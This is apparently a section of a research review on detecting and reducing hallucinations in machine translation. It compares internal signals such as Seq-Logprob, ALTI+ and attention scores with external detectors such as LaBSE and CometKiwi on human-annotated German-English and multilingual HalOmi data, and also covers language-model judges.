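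### Experiments in 2025 and 2026

Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *From Noise to Narrative*, examined what a transformer does internally when its input is meaningless. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal vectors down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained these on an image model's responses to 1.3 million pictures of random noise, then looked for real photographs that activated the same features. Many of the features corresponded to recognisable kinds of object. Adding some of these features to the model's computation changed its label for all 32 neutral images.

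When Suresh and colleagues shuffled pieces of real images or text, the number of active features rose, especially in the middle layers, and finer shuffling produced a larger rise. This may help explain Xu and colleagues' result. If a damaged source still activates many learned concepts, an attribution method will trace them back to the source even though nothing in the source justifies them. This connection is a conjecture, because Suresh and colleagues did not measure source contribution.

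They also had a small language model, Gemma 2B-IT, summarise texts, and found that the features active while it processed a text predicted how unfaithful its summary would be, as scored by an automatic model. Because the prediction uses only the input, it could flag the risk of a hallucination before the model writes the summary, but it can't identify which words are unsupported.

*Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk, 2026) tested the local and static patterns again on natural hallucinations. It used cross-attention from all six decoder layers to compare 324 hallucinations with 2,882 correct translations from Guerreiro and colleagues' annotated data. In the hallucinations, attention was further from an even distribution (0.296 against 0.249 in correct translations) and moved less between steps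 (0.082 against 0.124). In fully detached hallucinations, the same source position tended to receive the most attention at every step, and a score based on this had a ROC AUC of 0.957.

So attention can reveal staticity, at least in that system. But for oscillatory hallucinations, the same score had an AUC of 0.508, which is no better than guessing. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, repetitive outputs had shown the strongest staticity. The difference may come from how its examples were selected. The provoked hallucinations had to share almost no words with a good translation, whereas a natural one can follow the source for most of a sentence and then repeat a phrase.

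## Human-annotated translations from one German-English system

In 2022, Guerreiro and colleagues collected evidence on whether low use of the source goes with the hallucinations that a system produces on ordinary input, which experiments with provoked failures can't show. They didn't alter the source, the prefix or the training data, and they paid professional translators to label 3,415 outputs of one German-English system. Other researchers have since tested their own detectors on the same labels, so many methods can be compared on the same hallucinations. But all these results come from a single system, and some methods ranked differently in other languages.

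### The system and the sample

The system was a transformer of a standard small size called Transformer base, with about 77 million parameters. Guerreiro and colleagues took 5.8 million German-English sentence pairs from the data for a 2018 news translation competition, trained the model on two-thirds of them and held back the rest. After they filtered out badly matched pairs, about 1.3 million held-out sentences remained.

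There were too many translations to read, so the researchers used ten methods to select which ones the translators would see. Four were scores described earlier: Attn-to-EOS, Attn-ign-SRC, Seq-Logprob and dropout disagreement. Three were automatic quality scores: chrF and COMET, which compare a translation with a human reference, and COMET-QE, which works without one. The others were a rule for repeated phrases, a rule for outputs that the system gives for several sources, and a model trained to spot artificially replaced words. For each method, the researchers took the 250 worst-scoring translations and a random 250 from the worst 0.4%.

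The translators judged 2,048 of the translations correct. Of the rest, 294 were hallucinations (118 fully detached, 90 strongly detached and 86 oscillatory) and 1,073 had other errors. Dale and colleagues report 323 hallucinations and 1,044 other errors in the same data. Both counts leave 2,048 correct translations, so the 29 extra hallucinations must be translations that Guerreiro and colleagues counted as other errors.

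Using the ten methods to select the sample affects every score on it. The sample could not include a hallucination that all ten missed, so recall here means recall among hallucinations that at least one of them could detect. The sample also puts the ten methods at a disadvantage against later ones. It includes the worst false alarms of Seq-Logprob, because Seq-Logprob was used to select it, but no comparable set of false alarms from ALTI+ or Wass-to-Data. A later detector can therefore look more precise than Seq-Logprob partly because nobody searched 1.3 million translations for its false alarms.

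The fully detached hallucinations in the sample also include only 44 different English texts, since the system produced some of them, such as the one about the friendly staff, for more than one source. Only 4 of the 44 were exact copies of sentences in the training data, though the texts contained long passages that occur there often. In the noise experiment by Raunak and colleagues, by contrast, most hallucinations provoked by recurring targets were exact copies.

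### Ten methods compared

Guerreiro and colleagues counted a translation as flagged if a method ranked it in roughly the worst 0.4% of the held-out set. Seq-Logprob, which the model produces anyway when it translates, found more hallucinations than any other method that works without a reference translation, including several designed specifically to detect hallucinations. It found about as many as COMET, which needs a reference.

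Nearly all the translations that Attn-to-EOS flagged as hallucinations were correct, while Attn-ign-SRC was the second-best detector, after Seq-Logprob. The difference surprised Guerreiro and colleagues, because both scores were meant to catch attention fixed on the end-of-sentence token. Attn-ign-SRC also catches translations where the model's attention goes to punctuation and other uninformative tokens. But Seq-Logprob found nearly all the same hallucinations, and the researchers recommend using it instead.

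Methods from research on provoked or artificial hallucinations did badly. Some earlier researchers treated any translation with a chrF below 1% as a hallucination, but this rule flagged only two of the 1.3 million held-out translations. The model trained on artificially replaced words mostly flagged correct translations, perhaps because it classified synonyms and paraphrases as replacements. It was better at finding mistranslated names, which are closer to its training examples.

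The two simple rules found few hallucinations. The repetition rule flags an output if its most frequent four-word sequence occurs at least two more times than the source's most frequent one. It raised no false alarms but found only 32 of the 86 oscillatory hallucinations. The rule for recurring outputs flagged 47 translations, of which 10 were hallucinations and 18 were correct.

Seq-Logprob may miss hallucinations to which the model assigns high probability. *Fact over Fiction* reports cases in Sinhala-to-English translation that log-probability alone misses. This evidence is indirect, because a detector trained on synthetic errors identified the cases and people have not yet checked them. In the German-English data, a high-probability hallucination could enter the sample only if one of the other nine methods gave it a bad score.

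### Results by type of hallucination

Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues used the labels to test their optimal-transport scores, which measure how unusual the distribution of attention over the source is. The table gives ROC AUCs and the number of hallucinations (294). CometKiwi, a quality estimator, and LaBSE, a sentence-similarity model, are external models.

| Detector | All | Fully detached | Strongly detached | Oscillatory |
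|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attn-ign-SRC | 0.794 | 0.958 | 0.774 | 0.595 |
| Seq-Logprob | 0.834 | 0.956 | 0.802 | 0.711 |
| Wass-to-Unif | 0.804 | 0.964 | 0.722 | 0.698 |
| Wass-to-Data | 0.842 | 0.882 | 0.776 | 0.878 |
| Wass-Combo | 0.872 | 0.966 | 0.789 | 0.857 |
| ALTI+ | 0.843 | 0.982 | 0.738 | 0.714 |
| CometKiwi | 0.870 | 0.878 | 0.818 | 0.930 |
| LaBSE | 0.917 | 0.989 | 0.897 | 0.846 |

Almost every detector can separate fully detached hallucinations from other translations, and the overall ranking depends mostly on the other two types. Wass-Combo had the highest overall ROC AUC of the internal detectors because Wass-to-Data is much better than the rest at finding oscillatory hallucinations. It did slightly worse than Seq-Logprob on strongly detached ones. All internal detectors scored about 0.8 or less on that type, which may be partly because the translators who labeled the data often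 disagreed about it.

Wass-Combo produced many false alarms despite its overall AUC of 0.872. To catch 90% of the hallucinations (about 265), it had to flag 48% of the other translations (nearly 1,500). The false-positive rate at the same recall was 59% for Seq-Logprob, 66% for ALTI+ and 27% for LaBSE. For fully detached hallucinations alone, all four detectors had a false-positive rate below 5% at that recall.

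Many of the oscillatory hallucinations that Wass-Combo missed were mild, such as "Everywhere flexible and unmistakable in design and design." With a threshold that flagged about 1% of ordinary translations, more than 90% of the missed ones were also too mild for the repetition rule and quality filter to catch together. Attention is normal for most of such a sentence, and a reader would notice the clumsy repetition rather than be misled by it.

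### Attention layer by layer

The 2022 scores use only the last of the decoder's six layers. Onyshchuk and colleagues tested all six in 2026, and the table gives their ROC AUCs. Routing consistency is their score for attention that keeps returning to the same source position.

| Score | Fully detached | Strongly detached | Oscillatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wass-to-Unif, all layers | 0.937 | 0.629 | 0.568 |
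| Wass-to-Unif, last layer | 0.750 | 0.461 | 0.374 |
| Wass-to-Data, all layers | 0.801 | 0.770 | 0.790 |
| Routing consistency, all layers | 0.957 | 0.672 | 0.508 |

In the last layer, Wass-to-Unif's AUC is below 0.5 for the two subtler types, so it ranks these hallucinations as less suspicious than good translations. For fully detached hallucinations, its AUC is above 0.93 in the second to fifth layers but close to chance, at 0.584, in the first. Wass-to-Data shows no similar drop, and its AUC for oscillatory hallucinations is between 0.79 and 0.81 in every layer.

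The 2022 and 2026 versions of Wass-to-Unif measure different things, so the reversal doesn't necessarily contradict the 2022 results, in which the score reached 0.722 and 0.698 for these types from the same layer. The 2022 version averages attention over the whole translation before comparing it with an even distribution, and it ignores the distance between positions. The 2026 version compares them at each step and takes distance into account.

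A simple calculation suggests why the 2026 version fails in the last layer. If source positions run from 0 to 1, as the published values imply, a step with all its attention on one end of the source scores 0.5, and a step with all its attention in the middle scores 0.25. A faithful translation that attends to one source word after another would average about 0.33, which is also the last-layer average that Onyshchuk and colleagues measured for good and bad translations together. Strong concentration at each step is therefore normal in that layer, so the score is a poor measure of quality there. This finding is a reason for caution about the 2026 version, but it doesn't show that the 2022 detector ranks translations backwards.

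The two sets of results are also hard to compare because the labels differ. Onyshchuk and colleagues count 324 hallucinations and let a translation have more than one label, which gives 164 strongly detached cases instead of 90. Their comparison group is 2,882 "confirmed-correct" translations, meaning those with none of five specific error labels. The translators judged only 2,048 translations correct, so more than 800 in this group must have other errors.

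The step-by-step scores show a pattern that an average over the translation hides. In good translations, attention moves quickly around the source during roughly the first quarter of the output, then settles. In hallucinations, attention is concentrated from the first step, without this early scanning. A detector might therefore be able to stop a hallucination before the model finishes writing it, though the researchers did not test one.

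They also tested their attention scores on 1,116 summaries from AggreFact, a benchmark that labels summaries for faithfulness to the article. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on faithful summaries and the accuracy on unfaithful ones, where guessing gives 50%. With attention from the T5-base model, the detector reached 57.2% on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles and 57.6% on XSum, a dataset of very short BBC summaries. MiniCheck, an external model trained for such checks, reached 69.9% and 74.3%.

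Even these modest figures are probably too high, because the researchers chose the threshold on the same examples they used for evaluation. A classifier trained on attention scores from the CNN and Daily Mail summaries got 44.2% on XSum, which is worse than guessing. The test was also poorly suited to an internal detector, because AggreFact collects summaries by many different systems, so the attention seems to have come from a model that did not write them.

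Onyshchuk and colleagues explain the weak result by distinguishing between failing to attend to the source and misusing its content. A summariser can attend to the right sentence about a company's profits and still report a loss. Its attention would then look normal, however carefully a detector measured it. The same limit applies to translation, but it is less severe in this sample because many of the hallucinations are unrelated to the source.

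### Source contribution

Dale and colleagues tested whether source contribution, measured with ALTI+, is low in natural hallucinations. Earlier studies had examined this only for provoked hallucinations. The next table gives their results, which use the count of 323 hallucinations. LASER compares sentence vectors, as LaBSE does. XNLI is a model that estimates whether one text implies another, and they applied it in both directions between source and translation.

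| Detector | All: ROC AUC | All: precision at 90% recall | Fully detached: ROC AUC | Fully detached: precision at 90% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq-Logprob | 0.830 | 13.9% | 0.935 | 31.0% |
| ALTI+ | 0.849 | 12.5% | 0.987 | 67.4% |
| COMET-QE | 0.702 | 14.2% | 0.661 | 6.0% |
| LASER | 0.794 | 14.4% | 0.912 | 20.8% |
| LaBSE | 0.917 | 25.9% | 0.985 | 70.3% |
| XNLI | 0.909 | 24.1% | 0.987 | 60.4% |

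For fully detached hallucinations, ALTI+ had more than twice the precision of Seq-Logprob and did about as well as the best external models. To find 90% of these hallucinations (about 108 of 120), ALTI+ would have to flag about 160 translations and Seq-Logprob about 350. Some of this advantage may come from the use of ten methods to choose the sample, but the difference is large.

In this system, fully detached hallucinations usually have a low source contribution. The hallucinations that Xu and colleagues provoked did not, though their study used a different language pair, model and attribution method. Low source contribution can therefore be a good sign of one kind of failure even if not every hallucination has it.

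For all hallucinations together, ALTI+ had no such advantage. To catch 90% of them, it would have to flag about 2,300 of the 3,415 translations, or two-thirds, compared with about 2,100 for Seq-Logprob. Its precision would then be 12.5%, close to the 9.5% from flagging the entire sample.

One likely reason is the averaging over output tokens, since a few hallucinated tokens barely lower the average. Good translations also vary in score, so some will score the same as a partial hallucination, and any threshold that catches the hallucination will also flag those translations.

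The scores for strongly detached hallucinations fit this explanation. They have two peaks, one near the scores of fully detached hallucinations and one near those of ordinary translation errors. Seq-Logprob, which also averages over the output, shows the same pattern. Dale and colleagues did not test whether the share of hallucinated tokens accounts for the two peaks. The German-English labels apply to whole sentences, so they don't identify which words are unsupported.

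ALTI+ has difficulty detecting oscillatory hallucinations, possibly for a different reason. If a model keeps repeating a word that occurs in the source, each repetition can still draw on that word. The output is wrong because of how often the word appears, which source contribution doesn't measure.

### External models and combinations

LaBSE was the best single detector in both comparisons, and its training is a likely reason. It learned to pick out the correct translation of a sentence from a set of wrong ones, which is close to detecting a translation unrelated to its source. LASER produces the same kind of score but had a different training objective, and it did much worse. Dale and colleagues found that only LaBSE clearly ranked full hallucinations, partial hallucinations and other translations in order of severity.

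COMET-QE was good at finding ordinary errors but nearly useless for finding hallucinations. At 90% recall, its precision on fully detached hallucinations was 6.0%, compared with about 3.5% from flagging every translation. The usual explanation is that quality estimators learn from human ratings of translations that are mostly reasonable and rarely terrible. Some earlier researchers had counted a flagged translation as a hallucination only if its quality score was also low. When Guerreiro and colleagues applied this rule with COMET-QE, they lost nearly 80% of the hallucinations that Seq-Logprob had detected.

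Later estimators detect hallucinations much better. CometKiwi, whose training data include some hallucinations, raised the overall ROC AUC from 0.702 to 0.870. *xCOMET* (2023) describes models also trained on synthetic hallucinations. Without a reference translation, the largest reached 0.902 on the German-English data, with 0.959 for fully detached hallucinations and 0.866 for oscillatory ones. It did slightly worse overall with a reference, possibly because a hallucination can gain credit for some words it shares with the reference.

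Detectors miss different types of hallucination, so combining them should help. In *Enhanced Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation through Simple Detector Aggregation*, Himmi, Staerman and colleagues (2024) rescaled each detector's score according to its range on a reference set, weighted the original score by the result, and added up the weighted scores. They used 100,000 unlabelled translations as the reference set, but about 1,000 gave most of the benefit.

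| Combination | ROC AUC | False-positive rate at 90% recall |
|---|---|---|
| LaBSE alone | 0.917 | 27% |
| Seq-Logprob, ALTI+ and Wass-Combo | 0.891 | 43% |
| COMET-QE, CometKiwi and LaBSE | 0.933 | 21% |
| All six | 0.941 | 17% |

The three internal detectors together did worse than LaBSE alone, but adding them to the external ones improved the result. So a model's internal signals provide some information about hallucinations that comparing the two texts does not. A false-positive rate of 17% would still produce about two false alarms for every hallucination found in this sample.

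Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 54% for CometKiwi at 90% recall, while Himmi and colleagues report 35%, although both papers report the same ROC AUC of 0.870. The lower figure is more plausible because CometKiwi caught 90% of every type of hallucination with a false-positive rate of at most 43%, and a threshold that catches 90% of each type also catches 90% overall. If 35% is right, CometKiwi raised fewer false alarms than Wass-Combo, contrary to the original comparison.

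### Detect, then rewrite

A system can respond to an alarm by translating the sentence again. Guerreiro and colleagues proposed the following procedure, which they call DeHallucinator:

1. Flag a translation if its Seq-Logprob is below a threshold.
2. Translate the source ten more times with dropout switched on.
3. Score the new translations with COMET-QE and keep the best one.

They tested it on 200 translations that Seq-Logprob had flagged, and the translators labelled the replacements. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and the share of hallucinations fell to about a third of its former level. Almost all the false alarms, the third of flagged translations that were correct to begin with, remained correct.

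The system had translated the German remark about mobile phones as praise for friendly staff. In the new version, phones can apparently do everything "except on laundry and dustproofing." The wording is clumsy, and "dustproofing" should be "vacuuming," but the sentence is recognisably a translation of the source.

Random changes to the network were usually enough to get a good translation, so the model was able to translate most of these sentences. Guerreiro and colleagues attribute most hallucinations to bad luck during generation rather than to a deep defect. Fully detached hallucinations were the hardest to correct, perhaps because of their links to frequent passages in the training data.

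COMET-QE is useful in the rewriting step even though it is a poor detector. Detecting hallucinations requires recognising extremely bad translations among outputs for thousands of different sentences. Rewriting only requires choosing the best of ten translations of the same sentence, which is close to the quality ranking COMET-QE learned. Using Seq-Logprob instead gave slightly worse results but would not require a second model.

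Dale and colleagues examined both the rewriting and the choice in more detail. Dropout produced better alternatives than several other ways of varying a model's output, including forms of beam search designed for diversity. Quality was still improving at ten alternatives, so users with more computing power available could benefit from generating more.

Three annotators then judged rewritten translations of 200 sentences. According to the dataset's labels, 55% of the original translations were hallucinations, 25% had other errors and 20% were correct. After rewriting, 49% were correct when ALTI+ chose the replacement, 54% with COMET-QE and 56% with LaBSE. The hallucination rate was 22% with COMET-QE and 16% with LaBSE. The rates for ALTI+ and COMET-QE did not differ significantly, so choosing the translation that draws most on the source can work where no quality estimator exists for the language.

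These results are much weaker than 85%, although both studies used the same system, the same number of alternatives and, in one condition, the same quality estimator. Dale and colleagues' sample contained many hallucinations by design, and their annotators followed different guidelines. The success rate of rewriting therefore depends heavily on which translations the detector flags, and a detector with fewer false alarms will leave harder cases for the rewriting step.

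ALTI+ is also limited as a way of choosing between candidate translations, because once they all draw on the source to a reasonable extent, a higher source contribution doesn't make one better. Dale and colleagues measured the quality of the replacements with COMET, where higher is better. For fully detached hallucinations, choosing with ALTI+ raised the average score from −1.23 to −0.17, slightly more than COMET-QE did. For translations that were already correct, it lowered the average from 0.27 to 0.25, while COMET-QE raised it to 0.35.

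Rewriting flagged translations takes little extra computation if there are few of them. If the detector flags 0.4% of translations, generating ten alternatives for each adds roughly 4% to the number of translations the system has to produce. But good systems for well-resourced languages may seldom need rewriting. According to *xCOMET*, Vikas Raunak, Matt Post and Arul Menezes found only five hallucinations in more than 100,000 translations by Microsoft's commercial system in 2022.

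A later alternative is to train the model to avoid hallucinations. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* does this by training a language model to prefer good translations to hallucinated ones. Across five translation directions from English, the hallucination rate fell by 96%, according to the same automatic detector that the researchers had used to build the training data. As a check, they also counted hallucinations with the repetition rule, which is independent of the training data, and the average rate fell from 0.81% to 0.06%. However, in the German-English sample, that rule had missed most of the oscillatory hallucinations and all of the detached ones.

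## Human-annotated translations across many languages

The German-English results came from one small system translating in one direction. To test how well they hold for other languages, Dale and colleagues built *HalOmi*, a collection of translations in 18 directions with human labels for hallucinations and omissions. Several detectors ranked differently on this data. Wass-Combo, an attention score, had the highest overall ROC AUC of the internal detectors in German-English but did little better than guessing on *HalOmi*.

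### The HalOmi data

All the translations come from the 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200, an encoder-decoder nearly eight times the size of the German-English model. It was the smallest and probably the most popular model in its family, and the researchers thought it might hallucinate the most. Ten of the 18 translation directions are between English and a language with plenty of training data (Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian or Spanish). Six are between English and a language with little of it (Kashmiri, Manipuri or Yoruba). The last two are between Spanish and Yoruba, which the training data paired with English but never with each other.

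The source sentences came from a standard translation test set and, for most directions, also from comments on Wikipedia discussion pages. The researchers chose about a quarter of the translations at random. They selected the rest by using eight existing scores, including Seq-Logprob, ALTI+ and LaBSE, to find likely failures. The dataset has 2,865 translations, with between 144 and 197 per direction.

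One professional translator labelled each translation, down to individual words, and a second reviewed the labels. To separate hallucinations from mistranslations, they asked whether any source word belonged to the same category of meaning as the suspicious word, was related to it in meaning, or could plausibly explain it. The suspicious word counted as a hallucination only if no source word met any of these conditions. A sentence has a small hallucination if it contains one or two hallucinated words, a partial hallucination if it contains at least three, and a full hallucination if the source supports no more than one or two of its words.

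The researchers stopped the model from repeating any sequence of four tokens, which must have prevented most long oscillatory hallucinations. They also discarded garbled translations and those in the wrong language. HalOmi therefore mainly tests the detection of text detached from the source, from single added words to whole sentences.

The number of hallucinations varies greatly between translation directions. *Machine Translation Hallucination Detection for Low and High Resource Languages* (Benkirane, Gongas and colleagues, 2024) reports 5 hallucinations among 146 English-Russian translations but 109 among 152 translations from Manipuri to English. With only five English-Russian hallucinations, ranking one of them last instead of first would lower a detector's score for that direction by about 0.2.

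For languages with little training data, Dale and colleagues report more hallucinations in translations from English than into English. The counts support this only for full hallucinations. For example, 35 of 184 translations from English to Kashmiri were full hallucinations, compared with 15 of 151 from Kashmiri to English. The comparison is also uneven, because only the translations from English included Wikipedia comments.

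### Scores for whole sentences

The main measure is the share of all pairs of translations with different severity labels that the detector puts in the right order. With only two labels, this is the ordinary ROC AUC. *OTTAWA* (Huang, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for each translation direction, along with those of its own detector. The table gives averages.

| Detector | Hallucinations: high-resource | Hallucinations: low-resource | Hallucinations: Spanish-Yoruba | Omissions: all directions |
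|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq-Logprob | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| ALTI+ | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Transposed ALTI+ | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| Wass-Combo | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| LaBSE | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| BLASER-QE | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| OTTAWA | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.79 |

The best scores in the original HalOmi tests were 0.89 for high-resource directions and 0.79 for low-resource ones. Most external models got much worse when training data were scarce. XNLI, which had been one of the best detectors in German-English, fell almost to chance. The exception was BLASER-QE, a quality estimator built on multilingual sentence vectors. Its developers tuned it on about 123,000 human-rated translations covering 62 language pairs. It may also have benefited from not being one of the scores used to select the sample.

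Dale and colleagues conclude that internal methods perform best in low-resource directions. This holds for the comparison with XNLI, but LaBSE scored only 0.04 or 0.05 below the two best internal methods, whose scores had also dropped. An internal detector doesn't need a second model that handles Kashmiri, but it still depends on a translation model that handles Kashmiri poorly.

They also call Seq-Logprob the most robust score across directions. It had the highest average of the internal scores, 0.79 against 0.75 for ALTI+, and it beat ALTI+ in 12 of the 18 directions. But most of the difference in the averages comes from English-Russian, where Seq-Logprob scored 0.95 on the five hallucinations and ALTI+ scored 0.36. Without that direction, the averages are 0.78 for Seq-Logprob and 0.77 for ALTI+.

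The researchers attribute the changed ranking to earlier work's reliance on a single language pair, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the ranking also changed for German to English, the direction used in the earlier work. In this direction, Seq-Logprob scored 0.90, ALTI+ 0.80 and Wass-Combo 0.65. On the older data, Wass-Combo had scored highest of the three and Seq-Logprob lowest. The model, the texts and the labels had all changed as well. The new data had only 15 hallucinations in this direction, so the gap between 0.90 and 0.80 could be due to chance.

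The collapse of the attention scores is less likely to be an accident. Dale and colleagues tried eight versions of these scores, which averaged between 0.49 and 0.55 for hallucinations. They also reproduced the published German-English results to within about 0.02, so a faulty implementation is unlikely. NLLB's attention sink at the end-of-sentence token probably explains only part of the collapse.

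To test omission detection, the researchers used only translations without hallucinations. Seq-Logprob detected omissions poorly, perhaps because a model can end a translation early with high confidence. Transposed ALTI+ was the best of the original detectors. Wass-Combo, which was nearly useless for detecting hallucinations, reached 0.70 on omissions, possibly because attention never spreads over the part of the source that the model left out.

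### Which words are unsupported

HalOmi's word labels made it possible to test whether detectors can locate an error. A word split into several tokens received the worst of their scores. At detecting hallucinated words, ALTI+ had an average ROC AUC of 0.78, against 0.70 for log-probability. Its advantage was large in high-resource directions (0.87 against 0.73) but small in low-resource ones (0.69 against 0.66).

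ALTI+ may do better here because the scores of a few unsupported words aren't averaged with those of the rest of the sentence. The test may also favor ALTI+ because it counts errors by word. A full hallucination of twenty words supplies about twenty positive examples and an added "amigo" supplies one, so the score gives more weight to the severe cases that ALTI+ detects best.

The researchers looked for omitted source words by swapping the two texts, so that log-probability measured how well the model could predict the source from its translation. They report that ALTI+ also did better than log-probability at detecting omissions, but the best versions of the two methods both averaged 0.78 in Huang and colleagues' comparison.

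Log-probability and ALTI+ make different mistakes. Dale and colleagues observed that log-probability tends to flag the beginnings of words and sentences, where the model has many ways to continue, while ALTI+ tends to flag the ends of words. A logistic regression that combined their features improved detection of both hallucinations and omissions. Unlike the separate scores, the regression needs labelled words for training, but the researchers trained a single one for all languages.

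### Natural and induced errors

Dale and colleagues also tested whether a detector's results on induced hallucinations predict its results on natural ones. They multiplied the output of every cross-attention layer in NLLB by 0.3, which weakened the influence of the source but left the text fluent. Translators then labelled the new translations under the same guidelines.

The methods ranked differently on natural and induced translations. Seq-Logprob detected hallucinations better than ALTI+ on natural translations but worse on induced ones. For omissions, transposed ALTI+ was best on the natural data and XNLI on the induced data. The rankings may have differed because the altered model made more errors, and of different kinds. The researchers therefore reduced both datasets to the same number of examples for each combination of error type, text source and direction, but the rankings still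 disagreed.

The alteration probably favoured ALTI+ because it acts on the same part of the model that ALTI+ measures. As a simplified example, suppose that cross-attention supplies 60 units of a layer's output and the residual connection supplies 40. After the reduction, cross-attention supplies 18 units, and its share falls from 60% to 31%. The weakened source contributes to every failure produced this way, so these failures are easier to detect by measuring source use than natural failures, which may have other causes.

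A second cause may be how the researchers chose the factor of 0.3. They set it so that the average Seq-Logprob of the altered model's translations matched that of reference translations. Matching the averages doesn't show how the scores of good and bad translations differ, but it means the induced errors come from a model whose confidence was artificially adjusted.

### OTTAWA: looking for words without a counterpart

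OTTAWA is an external detector that matches each output word with a source word where possible. Ordinary word aligners assume that the translation is correct, so they tend to match every word, even an invented one. Huang and colleagues add an artificial "null" word to the source, to which output words can be matched when they don't fit anywhere else.

The method starts with a LaBSE vector for each word and the distances between the vectors, then solves an optimal-transport problem. Each of the $n$ output words must send a mass of $1/n$, each of the $m$ source words can receive at most $1/m$, and the null word can receive any amount. The null word is equally far from all output words, normally at the median distance between source and output words.

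Suppose this median is 0.7 and "amigo" is at least 0.8 from every source word. The null word is then the closer match for "amigo", while a correct word at 0.2 from its counterpart stays matched with it. The hallucination score is the share of unaligned output words plus the share of mass that went to the null word. To detect omissions, the method adds the null word to the output instead and looks for unaligned source words.

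The null word improves detection of hallucinations but not of omissions. With the same LaBSE vectors, OTTAWA averaged 0.79 for hallucinations, compared with 0.72 for a standard optimal-transport aligner, and both averaged 0.79 for omissions. The quality of the vectors also matters, as OTTAWA's average in low-resource directions fell from 0.67 with LaBSE to 0.56 with mBERT, a general multilingual model.

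OTTAWA computes separate scores, so it can usually tell a hallucination from an omission, which a single similarity score can't do. It also needs no access to the translation model. But ALTI+, which does, was better at locating hallucinated words (0.78 against 0.70), so access to the model still helped with that task.

### Language models as judges

Another option is to show a language model the source and the translation and ask whether the translation contains a hallucination. Benkirane and colleagues tested eight language models from 2024 on 16 HalOmi directions, and used German-English and English-German to choose prompts and thresholds. They mainly evaluated yes-or-no answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance:

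$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP\cdot TN - FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

Here $TP$ and $TN$ are the numbers of correct "yes" and "no" answers, and $FP$ and $FN$ are the numbers of false alarms and missed hallucinations. In high-resource directions, Llama3-70B scored 0.63 and BLASER-QE scored 0.46. In low-resource directions, the best judge, Claude Sonnet, scored about the same as BLASER-QE. Scores were poor between Spanish and Yoruba, at 0.28 for Claude Opus and 0.11 for BLASER-QE.

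On HalOmi's original ranking measure, however, BLASER-QE scored highest, with 0.81 overall against 0.65 for Claude Sonnet. The choice of threshold may explain the contradiction. BLASER-QE needs a threshold to answer yes or no, and the researchers set it on German and English data with only 29 hallucinations. It then missed many hallucinations in low-resource directions, as one would expect if it ranks translations well but its threshold is wrong.

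The ranking measure probably scores the judges too low. They gave each translation one of four severity labels, which produces many ties, and the measure probably counts ties as errors. One model scored 0.04 from English to Manipuri. If ties received half credit, as they usually do in a ROC AUC, the model would have had to rank the translations almost exactly backwards, which is unlikely. The published ranking results for Claude Opus and Llama3-70B are identical in every translation direction, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

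The yes-or-no comparison did not include Seq-Logprob or ALTI+, so it does not show how much a judge improves on internal scores. The models are also several generations old. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) instead gives a model a source and two candidate outputs and asks it to pick the one with the hallucination. This avoids having to choose a threshold, but a deployed detector usually has only one translation to judge.

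### When the translator is a language model

HalOmi's translations all come from one encoder-decoder model. *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation* tested low source contribution as a sign of hallucination in two decoder-only models, Llama 2 and Tower, a version of Llama 2 further trained on translation data. Both had seven billion parameters and received five sample translations with each source. The researchers measured contribution with the original ALTI and had Llama-3-70B label the fully detached hallucinations.

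| Model | Direction | ROC AUC of low source contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower | German to English | 0.973 |
| Tower | English to Russian | 0.887 |
| Llama 2 | English to Russian | 0.523 |

Unlike Llama 2's hallucinations, Tower's were usually exact copies of a sample translation. In one of these copies, the source contributed only about a quarter as much as the source side of the first sample. Source contribution detects these copies well, but so would a program that compares the output with the samples. Its performance on Llama 2 is close to guessing, and that result is a better indication of how well it detects other kinds of hallucination.

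A low source contribution can also accompany a correct translation if the model finds the answer elsewhere in the prompt. In another experiment, the researchers made the last sample a copy of the test sentence with its translation, so the model could answer correctly by copying. This sample's influence grew, especially in Tower. Translation memories, which supply earlier translations of similar sentences, could create the same situation.

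Language models also fail in ways that HalOmi excluded. Vasileva and Sim cite a 2023 finding by Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues that language models' hallucinations are mostly output in the wrong language, excess text and failed attempts to translate. *Challenging Multilingual LLMs* (2025), by Wu, Liu and colleagues at Tianjin University and Alibaba, introduces HalloMTBench, a benchmark built around this difference. It divides hallucinations into two classes. In instruction detachment, the model leaves the text untranslated or uses the wrong language. In source detachment, it adds unsupported content or repeats itself. For example, one model translated a remark about getting a television box for upstairs and added that the speaker had bought it on Tmall, a Chinese shopping site.

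Four commercial models translated about four million English sentences into 11 languages. Three other language models voted on which outputs were hallucinations, and professional linguists checked and classified the candidates. This produced 5,435 hallucinations from about 16 million translations, or roughly one in 3,000, not counting any that the three judging models missed. These models later agreed with the linguists on at least 93.7% of each type, but they had already flagged the same examples, so the figure doesn't measure how many hallucinations they miss.

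Wu and colleagues then gave the source sentences to 17 models, which hallucinated on between 33% and 84% of them. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, since the sentences were chosen for having caused hallucinations before. The leading language models had rates close to zero on older benchmarks, so the sentences that made the German-English system and NLLB hallucinate are of little use for collecting new hallucinations.

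The two classes of hallucination need different detectors. Wrong-language output made up about two-thirds of the hallucinations from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. When a model accurately translates an English phrase into Chinese instead of Japanese, the source supports every word, so source contribution should be normal. A language identifier would easily catch the error. For Qwen3-Max, 69% of the hallucinations were unsupported additions. Source contribution is more relevant to these, though a detector would have to work word by word to catch an addition as short as "on Tmall".

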